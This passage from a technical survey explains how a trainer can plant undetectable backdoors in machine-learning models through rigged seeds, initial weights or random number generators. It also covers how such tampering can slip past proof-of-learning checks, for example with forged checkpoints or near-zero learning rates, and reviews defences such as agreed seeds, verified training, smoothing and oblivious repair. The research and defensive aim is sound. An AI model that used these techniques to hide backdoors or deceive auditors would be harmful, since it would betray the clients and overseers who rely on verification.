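If the seeds are independent, the exact value is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With three restarts, a trainer can choose among four seeds and raise the probability of a 1% outcome to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, just under the bound of 4%.

For trapdoors, this makes no practical difference. A trainer who tries a billion billion seeds raises the probability from 10⁻⁸³⁹ to at most 10⁻⁸²¹. The same reasoning applies to secrets that exist but are hard to find. If an efficient search succeeds on one honest layer with negligible probability, having k layers to search makes success at most k times as likely, so the probability is still negligible for any feasible k.

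A trainer who can choose among several honestly trained models can still get outcomes that are fairly common among such models, because equally accurate models often disagree about individual inputs. Suppose one honest model in ten would approve a certain borderline loan application. A trainer who makes ten models has a 65% chance of getting at least one that approves it, and can deliver that one. Each of the ten models would pass every check on its own, because none contains a backdoor. The trainer has helped one customer but has no key that works on other inputs.

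Each of these tries requires a whole training run. If the trainer only cares about the random numbers, a try can take much less compute. In Choi and colleagues' scheme, the seed also determines which examples the trainer holds out for validation. Suppose the trainer holds out 1% of the data and wants to keep four particular examples out of training. A random order holds out all four with a probability of 0.01⁴, or 1 in 100 million. The 32-bit number r has about 4.3 billion possible values, so about 43 of them hold out all four. The trainer can find one by shuffling the list with different values of r, without training anything.

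Making r shorter would not solve the problem, because the trainer can change one bit of one example and get a new set of seeds to try. Computing the seed from the data stops the trainer from fitting the data to a known seed, but it does not limit the number of tries. A limit requires somebody else to issue the seeds and count them.

With several servers, a trainer who colludes with some of them can get extra tries without asking for a new seed. If ten colluding servers reveal last in a simple commit-and-reveal protocol, k can be as high as 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The Tezos documentation page *Randomness generation* describes the output of the blockchain's commit-and-reveal step as biasable. The blockchain feeds this output into a delay function, but falls back on the biasable output if nobody publishes the delayed result. A verifier that takes seeds from such a source would have to check which of the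 two values it received.

To keep k small, the verifier can issue one seed per commitment and require the trainer to reuse it after a crash. It also has to record abandoned runs, since a trainer who dislikes a model can claim that the machine failed. And it has to know each trainer's identity, because the same trainer could register one project under several names and submit only the best model.

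## Proving that a training run used the agreed seed

An agreed seed helps only if the trainer uses it, so the verifier has to check both the starting weights and the training that followed.

### Checking the starting weights

A verifier who knows the seed can check a frozen layer directly in the finished model. Training changes the other layers, so the trainer has to supply a saved copy of their starting values, which the verifier compares with the weights the seed generates.

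The two sets of weights should match exactly, because even a small tolerance allows the 2022 backdoor. The earlier example had 10,000 inputs, a key of length 6.3 and rows of length about 100. A trainer can start from the honest rows and shift each one until its inner product with the key is a half-integer. This changes the inner product by at most 0.5, so the row has to move by at most 0.5/6.3, or about 0.08, which is less than 0.1% of its length. A verifier who subtracted the honest layer from the delivered one could notice that all the differences point in the same direction, but a check that only measured distances would accept the rigged layer.

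Without an agreed seed, the verifier can only run a statistical test on the starting weights, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that Jia and colleagues use in *Proof-of-Learning*. In their experiments, weights from the image classifier ResNet-20 failed the test after an average of seven training steps, and weights from the larger ResNet-50 failed after one. The test therefore detects when a trainer passes off a trained model as a newly initialized one.

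However, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, found a simple way around it. The attacker draws honest random numbers and then rearranges them, putting the largest number where the desired final weight is largest, the second largest where it is second largest, and so on. Here is an example with four weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
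|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired final weights | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −1.1 |
| Honest random draw | 0.5 | −0.7 | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| Same numbers, rearranged | 1.3 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.7 |

Rearranging the numbers reduces the distance to the final weights from 1.59 to 0.67. A test of how the values are distributed gives the same result before and after, because rearranging doesn't change the values. An agreed seed defeats this trick because it also determines each number's position.

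### Repeating parts of the run

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to settle disputes about who trained a model. The trainer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every k steps and records which examples it used in between. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the next k steps and measures the distance between its result and the trainer's next checkpoint. If the distance is below a set tolerance, the segment passes. To save work, the verifier repeats only the few segments with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data.

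The tolerance allows for hardware noise. When Jia and colleagues repeated a ResNet-20 run of 78,000 steps with the same starting weights and data order, the two runs' final weights were 96% as far apart as those of independently trained models. Software settings that force deterministic operations reduced this to 57%. Repeating a single step from a saved checkpoint gave an error of only about 0.1%. A verifier can therefore check short segments but not the whole run.

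Attackers can use the tolerance to forge a record. Zhang and colleagues place fake checkpoints at equal intervals between the starting weights and the final weights. They alter the training examples slightly so that training on them hardly changes the weights. When the verifier repeats a segment, the weights end up near where they began, which is also near the next fake checkpoint.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack fails if the verifier requires short segments and a tight tolerance. They also found a simpler attack that works even under those conditions and needs no training. The attacker records a learning rate (the number that scales every training step) close to zero, so the verifier's repetition barely moves the weights, whatever the data. This attack passed with a tolerance of 0.8% of the distance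 between two independently trained models, even when the verifier repeated every segment. At that tolerance, about 125 fake segments cover the whole distance.

A trainer that has committed to the data and code can no longer change the examples or the learning rate, but it can still train each segment honestly and then shift the weights toward a model it prefers by slightly less than the verifier's tolerance. The verifier starts every repetition from the trainer's own checkpoint, so it measures each shift separately and never measures the total. Honest training may undo some of the shifts, but the check doesn't guarantee this. The run can therefore start from the correct weights and still produce a model that the agreed seed would not have produced.

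Fang and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, under which the error in a segment must be smaller than both the change the trainer reports and the change the verifier finds. The rule stopped all the attacks known at the time, but they could not prove that it stops every attack. It still allows a deviation almost as large as the change honest training would produce.

Repeating only some of the segments gives an attacker another way to cheat. If the verifier always checks the five largest changes in each pass through the data, the attacker can make five large, genuine changes and invent the rest. Fang and colleagues tested this attack, and it worked every time. Picking segments at random prevents the attacker from controlling which ones are checked, but the verifier can easily miss a single bad segment. If a run has 18 segments and the verifier repeats three at random, the verifier has only a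 1 in 6 chance of finding it.

### Checking the data order

In the scheme by Choi and colleagues, which computes the seed from the training data, the verifier also has to check the order of the examples. This is harder than checking the starting weights, because the checkpoints don't record the order. The check relies on the fact that language models briefly memorize the examples they have just seen. For each example that the seed assigns to a segment, the verifier checks whether the model improved more on it than on the median training example. If the trainer used some other order, about half of the examples will pass, and 70 or more out of 100 would pass by chance only about 4 times in 100,000.

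This test can show which segment an example belonged to, but not its place within the segment. It takes little compute, though. Choi and colleagues tried their method on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which they trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. Testing 1% of the examples in each segment took 1.3% as much compute as the training run, not counting any segments that the verifier repeats.

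The method also catches a trainer who adds a lot of undeclared data to one segment, because the weights then change more than usual. It misses small additions of data and small changes to the weights, and Choi and colleagues warn that either could insert a backdoor.

Fixing the starting weights of a linear model barely restricts where training can end, because training converges to nearly the same weights from any start. In deeper networks, swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the network's behavior unchanged. A layer with ten units has 3.6 million such arrangements, and training from random weights is equally likely to end in any of them. Choi and colleagues use this to argue informally that a trainer who wants to reach one specific set of weights would have to try an impractical number of seeds, though they acknowledge that one of the argument's assumptions sometimes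 fails. The argument also gives little protection against backdoors, because an attacker could use any of the arrangements, which all behave the same way.

### Why the same seed gives different weights

The verifier needs a tolerance when comparing weights because two honest runs with the same seed usually don't give identical results. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, if a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different models of processor split them differently. The resulting tiny differences then grow over thousands of training steps.

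In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh try to remove these differences. The trainer and an auditor both compute with more digits than the model needs and round the result after each operation. This usually erases the differences, which affect only the last digits. The exceptions are values close to the point where rounding switches from down to up:

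| | Trainer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Computed value | 0.124999 | 0.125001 |
| Rounded to two digits | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Rounded with the trainer's log | 0.12 | 0.12 |

When a value is close to the point where rounding switches from down to up, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. The trainer must not record a direction for values far from that point. For example, if the trainer had 0.120001 and recorded "down", it would get 0.12, but an auditor with 0.119999 would get 0.11. With ordinary rounding, both would get 0.12. The method therefore needs a reliable limit on how much the results from two processors can differ.

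With this method, three types of NVIDIA processor produced identical weights when fully training ResNet-50, which has 23 million parameters, and when fine-tuning a GPT-2 model with 117 million. The auditor can therefore check for an exact match. The trainer and the auditor each store hashes of their checkpoints in a tree, where each hash covers the two below it, and compare the top hashes. If these differ, they search down the tree for the first checkpoint where they disagree. This takes about 15 comparisons for 18,000 checkpoints, and a judge then only has to repeat the training between two neighboring checkpoints.

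In the original scheme, the auditor uses random numbers supplied by the trainer. If the auditor instead computes them from the agreed seed, a trainer who started from other weights fails at the first checkpoint. However, the auditor has to repeat the entire run, so somebody has to pay for training twice.

A dishonest trainer can falsify some entries in the log of rounding decisions. Each false entry can change a number only by the smallest possible step, and an auditor can reject entries for values that it does not find close to a switching point. But the trainer can choose the remaining entries freely, and Jia and colleagues found that rounding differences alone can lead to very different final weights. A trainer could therefore run the training several times from the same seed with different rounding choices and keep the result it likes best. Steering the model to one specific set of weights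 would be much harder, because a trainer cannot easily foresee the effect of a rounding choice thousands of steps later.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier check a training run without repeating it or seeing the training data. The trainer commits to its data and final weights, then proves that running the agreed algorithm on the data produces those weights. The proof covers every addition and multiplication in the run, so the verifier doesn't have to allow a margin of error that a cheater could exploit. Proof systems typically use whole numbers modulo a large prime, which have the same sum in any order, so a model trained in this arithmetic doesn't have the rounding problem.

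The training algorithm cannot stay secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the proof has to encode the training process, which companies often treat as a trade secret. This disclosure helps the verifier check the seed, because the verifier needs to know how the code expands it into random values.

A proof that starts from weights of the trainer's own choice is valid even if the first layer is rigged, so the claim to be proved has to include the seed. How it does so depends on who knows the seed:

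- If the seed is public, the verifier can expand it and supply the starting weights as a fixed input to the proof. The proof does not need to cover the expansion.
- If only the trainer knows the seed, as in the version of Blum's protocol described earlier, the expansion has to be part of the proof. The trainer then also has to prove every hash and every conversion from random bits to a weight.

The main obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. In 2023, Sanjam Garg and colleagues built an early practical protocol for logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear classifier. Kaizen, a 2024 system by Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues, handles VGG-11, an image classifier with several layers. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) put Kaizen's proving time at about 15 minutes per training step, and Srivastava and colleagues give 22 minutes for a batch of 16 inputs. At 15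 minutes per step, proving a run of 78,000 steps would take more than two years.

For the bank's loan classifier, the kind of proof that takes less computation may be enough. If Snoogle uses random Fourier features, the bank itself can check the frozen layer, and Snoogle only has to prove that it correctly fitted the linear classifier on top, for example by logistic regression.

Newer systems have made progress, but they do not prove that someone trained a large network from an agreed seed. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. Liang and colleagues' system for language models has "proof of training" in its full name, but it proves nothing about the training run. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor picks some test texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model predicts them. Proving the main operations took 41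 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

Such a proof does not involve the seed. A model with a rigged layer would pass as long as it did well on the auditor's texts, just as Snoogle's classifier passes the bank's accuracy check. Liang and colleagues also prove their claims for a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole-number units, so the auditor would still have to check that the trainer's deployed model matches this copy.

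Secure hardware is a faster alternative. Some processors, including NVIDIA's H100, can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of what they ran, and that statement could include the seed. Srivastava and colleagues note that this still slows training, and that clients lose all protection if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one processor.

### The code between the seed and the weights

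Even with a fair seed and a check of every training step, the trainer can cheat in the program that turns the seed into random numbers. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson demonstrated this kind of attack on randomized smoothing, a method for measuring how robust a classifier is. The method adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and counts how often the classifier gives each answer. If the most common answer gets a share p of the votes, the method certifies that no change smaller than

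σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can flip that answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard bell curve has a share p of its area.

The formula is valid only if the noise has standard deviation σ. Suppose an input lies 0.5 away from a straight boundary between two answers, and σ is 0.5. The noise leaves the input on the correct side 84% of the time, and the formula gives 0.5, which is the true distance. If the generator secretly produces noise with half that standard deviation, the share rises to 97.7% and the formula gives 1.0, so the certificate overstates the classifier's robustness by a factor of two.

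Dahiya and colleagues changed a generator's noise distribution subtly enough that it still passed NIST's official randomness tests at the default settings, whereas halving the noise would be easy to catch. They argue that similar attacks are possible on other methods that depend on random noise, such as differential privacy.

An agreed seed makes such statistical tests unnecessary, because the verifier can compute exactly which numbers the generator should produce. The verifier must use its own copy of the generator, because if the trainer's software is rigged, running it will reproduce the rigged weights and show a perfect match.

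For two independent programs to give the same weights, the specification must fix every choice that affects the result. The formula from the previous section turns two numbers u and v into a Gaussian weight. With u = 0.5 and v = 0.1, it gives 0.953. A program that uses the sine instead of the cosine gives 0.692, and one that swaps u and v gives −2.146. All three programs produce valid Gaussian numbers, but a verifier who used a different one from the trainer would accuse an honest trainer of cheating. A trainer who could choose among them after seeing the seed would also have two extra sets of initial weights to pick from.

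A complete specification therefore has to fix at least:

- the format of the seed, including the order of its bytes;
- the hash function or generator, with sample outputs for testing;
- which output belongs to which weight;
- how the program turns bits into weights, including how precisely it computes logarithms and cosines and how it rounds the result;
- the method for shuffling the data;
- a separate label for each use, such as starting weights, data order and dropout, so that drawing one more number for dropout does not change the data order.

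Giving every output a fixed place also helps when many processors share the work. Because each number depends only on the seed, the label and the position of the weight, the processors can work in any order, and a verifier can check a few thousand weights without generating all the others. If the processors took numbers from a common stream instead, the weights would depend on the order in which the processors took them.

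### How far the checks reach today

A verifier can expand the seed and compare the starting weights for a model of any size, since this takes far less computation than training. Checking the rest of the run is much harder. Srivastava and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-2, but the start-up in their opening example wants to fine-tune a language model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many. Kimi K2, an open model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion. Liang and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that proving every training step remains impractical for large language models.

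Developers now train many language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own training examples by attempting tasks. Choi and colleagues' method doesn't apply there, because nobody can hash data that doesn't exist yet. A fixed seed can still determine the starting weights and the model's random choices during training, but the verifier would have to repeat the model's attempts as well as the training steps.

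Srivastava and colleagues wrote in 2024 that commercial training services, including OpenAI's fine-tuning service, require clients to trust them to train correctly. Some open developers reveal more, such as the research group EleutherAI, which published the exact data order for its Pythia language models. Choi and colleagues used that order to test their method. Publishing the order lets outsiders check whether the checkpoints fit it, but doesn't show how many other orders the developer may have tried first. Preventing the developer from choosing among orders would require a seed from someone else.

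## Whether rigged weights survive training and can be repaired

The cosine backdoor is in a layer that training does not change. In most networks, though, training changes every weight by gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues asked, but did not answer, whether a trainer could plant a backdoor in the random starting weights so that it remains usable and undetectable after training.

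Four years later, Collins and colleagues still listed persistence as untested. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the 2022 proof does not apply to pre-trained models, because nobody has an exact formula for the distribution of their weights. The backdoor by Bogdanov and colleagues does not settle the question either, since it also relies on a random first layer.

### What training does to the key

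Training cannot make rigged starting weights detectable. The reasoning of the 2022 proof still applies, because anyone with a fast test for the trained networks could also test starting weights by training a network from them and running the test on the result.

Whether a backdoor's key still works after further training is an open question. A client without the key cannot check this, so it can never confirm that the training has removed a backdoor.

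The backdoor should survive training that moves each row by much less than 4% of its length, provided the movement is unrelated to the key. This estimate comes from the construction, not from an experiment. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the key has a length of 6.3 and each row has a length of about 100. If training shifts a row's inner product with the key from 3.5 to 3.75, adding the key no longer flips that feature but gives it a value unrelated to the original. If the shift is 0.5, adding the key has no effect. To produce a shift of 0.25, a row has to move by only 0.04 if it moves exactly along the key, but by about 4 if it moves in a random direction, because only about 1% of that movement is along the key.

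Very wide networks can train this way because their output is a sum over so many units that a slight change in each can change the total a lot. Theorists call this the lazy regime. But the shifts are coordinated, so their effects on the key could also add up. How much they add up depends on the data. A gradient step moves a row by some multiple of each training input x, which changes the row's inner product with the key by the same multiple of ⟨x, key⟩. Most inputs have little overlap with a key whose few non-zero entries are in random positions.

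Rigged weights are less likely to survive in networks that learn features, because training moves the first-layer weights a long way to pick out useful patterns. Nothing in honest data would keep the inner products near half-integers as the weights move.

The one exception is when an attacker who knows the data puts the key in positions where every training input is zero, such as the black border around scanned digits. The weights on those inputs have zero gradient, so plain gradient descent never changes them. But a person might notice bright dots in the border, and a careful client would remove inputs that never vary.

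Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, compared the lazy and feature-learning regimes for a different attacker, who adds a trigger pattern to some of the training data and changes the labels. They analyzed a single unit that responds to one direction in the input. In the lazy regime, that direction stays frozen at a random value, and its typical overlap with the trigger is 1/√d of the maximum for d input dimensions, or 1% when d is 10,000. When they trained the direction on the poisoned data, the overlap was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. As a result, an attacker who poisons 100 times fewer examples needs a trigger ten times as strong in the lazy regime, but only about three times as strong with feature learning. Feature learning helps the attacker this way only if the trigger is in the training data, and an attacker who controls only the randomness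 cannot put it there.

Other work asks whether a backdoor in a finished model survives when the client trains it further. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) gives an approximate rule. Let G be the gradient of the client's training loss and B the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is high when the backdoor works badly. A small step with learning rate η changes the backdoor loss by about

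−η ⟨G, B⟩.

With G = (2, 1), B = (1, −3) and η = 0.1, the inner product is −1, so the backdoor loss rises by 0.1 and the backdoor gets weaker. If the two gradients pointed in similar directions, the client's own training would strengthen the backdoor. The rule holds only for small steps, because both gradients change during training.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) tests an already backdoored image classifier after five more epochs (passes through the data) of training. Training from random weights usually takes far longer, so a backdoor that survives a test like this might not survive a full training run.

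Planted weights can survive training if the attacker doesn't need them to look random. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) describes starting weights that make a model record its training data for an attacker to extract later. To keep these weights stable, the attacker relies on most of the network staying frozen. The attacker also makes the important weights too large for training noise to disturb, and connects the backdoor to a wrong answer with a much larger weight than to any other answer. A verifier who compared these weights with the output of an agreed seed would reject them.

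### Scrambled starting weights

Bad starting weights can also do lasting damage without a key. In *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (2019), Grosse, Trost and colleagues sampled random weights correctly and changed only their order. The paper appeared in 2020 as *On the Security Relevance of Initial Weights in Deep Neural Networks*.

The attack exploits ReLU units, which output 0 whenever their input is negative. Suppose the inputs are positive, as pixel values usually are, and each of two layers has two units. The attacker arranges the honest numbers like this:

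| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights | −0.5, −0.2 | 0.6, 0.3 |
| First-layer output for the input (0.5, 0.8) | 0 | 0.54 |
| Second-layer weights | 0.7, −0.4 | 0.2, −0.6 |
| Second-layer output | 0 | 0 |

The first layer's negative weights are all in unit 1, which therefore outputs 0 for any positive input. In the second layer, the negative weights are the ones that multiply unit 2's output, so both units output 0 as well. A ReLU unit with a negative input also has zero gradient, so training cannot repair the weights.

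A network that learned nothing would arouse suspicion, so Grosse and colleagues weakened the attack in two ways. In the "soft knockout", they shrank the block of small weights so that some units might still respond. This gave them little control, because fully connected networks either failed completely or reached normal accuracy after longer training. In the "shift" attack, they moved the columns of the second layer so that a chosen number of units stayed active. About ten active units were enough for normal accuracy on handwritten digits, and fewer limited what the network could learn.

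| Task | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | over 98% | about 50% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pictures of clothes | over 90% | slightly over 50% |
| CIFAR-10, small color photographs | 65% | about 50% |

The experiments covered 50 networks, trained with different seeds, for each setting. The training loss looked normal, and a user would probably look for the fault elsewhere. In 115 relevant questions about failing networks on programming forums, most answers suggested a bug, a problem with the data or a different model. Only four contained advice that might have exposed the attack.

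This is sabotage rather than a backdoor, because it lowers accuracy on all inputs and gives nobody control over particular answers. The resulting model also fails the bank's ordinary accuracy test. The rearranged layer also doesn't look random to anyone who compares the rows, since the small values are all in one block. The soft-knockout results are still relevant to whether rigged weights survive training, because in fully connected networks the damage lasted where gradients were blocked and disappeared where they could flow.

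An honestly chosen seed makes this attack practically impossible. In a layer of 20 by 20 weights, the chance that a random order puts the smaller half of the values in the top ten rows is about 1 in 10¹¹⁹.

### Three copies and a vote

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can make any network that already contains a backdoor resist gradient descent. They call a network persistent for a given loss if the gradient of that loss is zero at the network's current weights, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

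To make a network with outputs 0 and 1 persistent, the trainer puts three identical copies side by side and adds a unit that outputs 1 if

v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2,

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the copies' answers. If all three answer 1, the sum is 3. Changing one weight in one copy can change at most that copy's answer, which lowers the sum to 2 and leaves the majority as it was. The voting unit is just as stable, because its threshold can be anything between 0 and 3 while the copies agree. No small change to any single weight therefore affects the output, so every entry of the gradient is zero for every loss function. The new network gives the same answers as the old one, is about three times as large and has one more layer.

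Each entry of a gradient measures the effect of changing one weight alone, so the proof does not cover a client who changes many weights at once, for example by adding noise to all three copies. The client could also notice that the model contains three copies of everything and that training has no effect on the model.

The theorem barely applies to rigged randomness, because a trainer who has to use the agreed architecture cannot add copies of the network or a voting unit. The trainer also could not start from such a network, because its gradients are all zero and it could not learn.

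Most natural versions of the backdoor based on digital signatures survive training even without the three copies. The client's training data contain no valid signatures, because only the key holder can make them. The signature-checking module therefore never activates during training, and if it ends in a ReLU or a threshold, its gradients are zero.

### Averaging over noisy inputs

A client who cannot find a backdoor may still be able to make it harmless. In Quanta Magazine's article on the 2022 work, co-author Or Zamir compares this to people washing their hands without first looking for germs.

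Randomized smoothing, the noise method for measuring robustness, can also serve as a repair. The client averages the model's answers over many copies of each input x, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every entry. If h is the original model, with outputs between −1 and 1, and t is the noise, the smoothed model is

h̃(x) = average of h(x + t).

Goldwasser and colleagues prove two things about it. For any two inputs x and y,

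|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ 3.84 × ‖x − y‖ / σ,

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. This holds for every model h, however maliciously somebody built it. They describe σ as the threshold up to which smoothing protects, but the bound becomes useful only well below σ. At a distance of σ it allows a difference of 3.84, which is more than the full range of outputs.

The second result bounds the loss of accuracy from smoothing. If the inputs are uniformly distributed over some region and the true answer changes by at most L per unit of distance, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error. The client can also measure the smoothed model's accuracy directly, without these assumptions.

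Suppose d is 10,000, L is 0.001, the model's average error is 0.1 and σ is 1. The smoothed model then has an error of at most 0.3, and a change of length 0.065 or less moves its output by at most 0.25. About 1,060 noisy copies are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99% probability, whatever the size of the model.

The cosine key in the same example has a length of 6.3, about 100 times what this setting protects against. The key flips the answer for nearly every input, including the noisy copies, so it flips the smoothed answer too. If 80% of an application's copies receive +1, the average is 0.6, and after the customer adds the key it is about −0.6. Increasing σ to 100 would limit the key's effect on the average to about 0.24. Because the key roughly reverses the average, that limit can hold only if the average is within about 0.12 of zero for every application, which leaves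 the bank with almost no information. This follows from the construction; Collins and colleagues did not test smoothing.

Smoothing is better suited to backdoors that depend on exact, isolated inputs. For example, noise destroys a digital signature hidden in the last digits of an application. But an attacker who knows σ can plan a larger change to the input and encode the signature with an error-correcting code, so that the module can read it despite the noise. The client can respond by increasing σ, but this makes the model less accurate.

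Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, object more generally that smoothing works only if the model is right on most inputs close to x. An attacker targeting one person can make the model wrong on every input near that person's data without visibly affecting its average accuracy. Smoothing also requires noise that nobody has tampered with, because the attack in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* works by rigging it.

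### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Their own method queries the model on random inputs rather than on inputs near x. It builds on a trick from the 1980s for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program that adds numbers modulo 100 is wrong on a random 15% of its inputs. To compute 17 + 25, a user picks a random number, say 40, and asks the program for 17 + 40, for 25 − 40, and for the sum of the two results. The correct answers are 57, 85 and 42. Each step has a 15% chance of failing, so the result is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

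For machine-learning models, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define security by comparison with a "canonical" model, which the client would have been happy to receive and which does not depend on the suspicious model. Whatever the attacker did, the repaired model must be accurate and behave essentially like the canonical one. The suspicious model must be accurate on average, which the client can test. The client has to take on trust only an assumption about the true relationship between inputs and answers. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since they show that no method of this kind can work for every distribution of data.

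One of their methods handles inputs made of random bits, written as +1 and −1. Any function of such bits is a weighted sum of products of bits. For example, the majority of three bits is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The method assumes that the true function is close to one in which every weight is either zero or fairly large. If a backdoored model gives the wrong answer on 1% of inputs, each weight changes by at most 0.02, so the large ones still stand out. The repair then has two steps:

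1. Query the model to find out which products have large weights. An algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin does this efficiently.
2. Estimate those weights again from fresh, trustworthy data, and build a new model from them.

The new model takes nothing from the old one except the list of products, which is the same for every sufficiently accurate model. The attacker so has no influence on the result, and the result's total variation distance from the canonical model is negligible. The assumption covers functions that depend on only a few bits and shallow decision trees. If the products contain up to about log n of the n bits, the repair takes less work than learning the function from scratch.

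Another method covers functions that are nearly linear and gives a clean answer for one input at a time. To find the answer at x, it draws a random line through x and picks two points on the line in such a way that each of them, taken alone, is a uniformly random input. It queries the model at these points and extends the straight line through the two answers back to x. Here is an example in which the model has a backdoor at x:

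| Distance from x | True value | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.9 |

The answers 5.1 and 7.9 give a slope of 1.4 and a value of 2.3 at x. The method doesn't query the model at x, so its answer of 9 there has no effect. Repeating this with other lines and taking the median removes the influence of the few points where the model is badly wrong.

In the example, two errors of 0.1 grow to 0.3. With more inputs, the errors grow further, because nearly all random points in a high-dimensional region are close to its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, half of all points are more than 0.993 from the center. Both points on a line through the center are therefore likely to be far from it and close to each other, which makes the extended line unreliable. With n inputs, an answer within δ of the canonical value requires a model that is accurate to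 within δ/(20n) almost everywhere. For 100 inputs and δ = 0.1, the model must be accurate to within 0.00005.

The attacker can also choose where the answer falls within the error margin. An improved version prevents systematic bias and reduces the growth of errors, if the noise in the true data is harmless. A third version handles polynomials, where the errors grow much faster as the degree increases.

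The linear method needs no training data, and the number of queries it makes does not depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. But a bank has little reason to believe that repayment is nearly linear in a customer's details, or that its applicants are uniformly distributed over a convex region. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work for real models.

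### Repair or an agreed seed

| | Agreed seed and verified training | Randomized smoothing | Oblivious defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the client acts | Before and during training | With every query | After delivery, or with every query |
| Main cost | A proof of training or a repeated run | Many queries per answer, and some accuracy | Queries to the model, and for some versions fresh data |
| What the client must know | The exact data and code | How much a backdoor changes the input | The general form of the true function |
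| What it protects against | Secrets planted through the randomness | Small changes to the input, whatever their origin | Any backdoor in a sufficiently accurate model |

An agreed seed works for complicated functions, because its guarantee doesn't depend on what the model is learning. It can't help a client who already has a model trained from an unknown seed, and it doesn't protect against anything the trainer put into the data or code. Repair can be used in both cases, but so far it has been proven to work only for simple functions or small changes.

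For a classifier with random Fourier features, an easier option than any of these repairs is for the bank to draw new random rows itself and refit the linear classifier. Snoogle's key would almost certainly not work with the new rows. But fitting the linear classifier is the only real training in this method, so the bank would be doing the work it had hired Snoogle to do.

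## Backdoors in deep networks that no test can find

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues showed how a trainer can hide a backdoor in the random first layer of a deep network. If the layer compresses its input strongly enough, even a client with unlimited computing power can barely tell it from one drawn honestly. A client who distrusts the layer can't simply redraw it, because many trained layers depend on it and the client would have to repeat all of the training.

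### A change that cancels out

The construction works for networks that meet three conditions:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and training never changes this matrix. It has m rows and n columns, with m well below n, so it compresses n input numbers into m outputs.
2. The later layers stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by limited factors.
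3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Random compression is a common technique because it roughly preserves the distances between inputs. The condition on the later layers is more restrictive. It excludes ordinary ReLU units, which erase all differences between negative numbers, but allows leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative numbers by a small slope such as 0.01. Later layers also can't have fewer outputs than inputs.

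The backdoor key is a list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. To use it, the key holder adds z to an input x. Since

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

the first layer gives nearly the same output as before, and the later layers cannot enlarge the difference much. The network therefore gives almost the same output for x and x + z, whatever x is. Cryptographers call such a pair a collision.

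The trainer creates the key and the matrix together:

1. Toss n coins to choose the signs in z.
2. For each row, draw a target b from a bell curve with variance n, keeping only values between −κ√n and κ√n. The trainer chooses κ, and a smaller κ gives a better key.
3. Draw an honest Gaussian row g and correct it so that its inner product with z is exactly b. The corrected row is g + ((b − ⟨g, z⟩)/n) × z.

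Here is one row for n = 4 and b = 0:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Inner product with z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key z | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Honest row | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| Corrected row | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The correction changes each weight by 0.35 in this small example. With n inputs, the typical change is about 1/√n, or 0.01 when n is 10,000. The trainer then trains the other layers exactly as an honest trainer would.

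### Collisions and flipped answers

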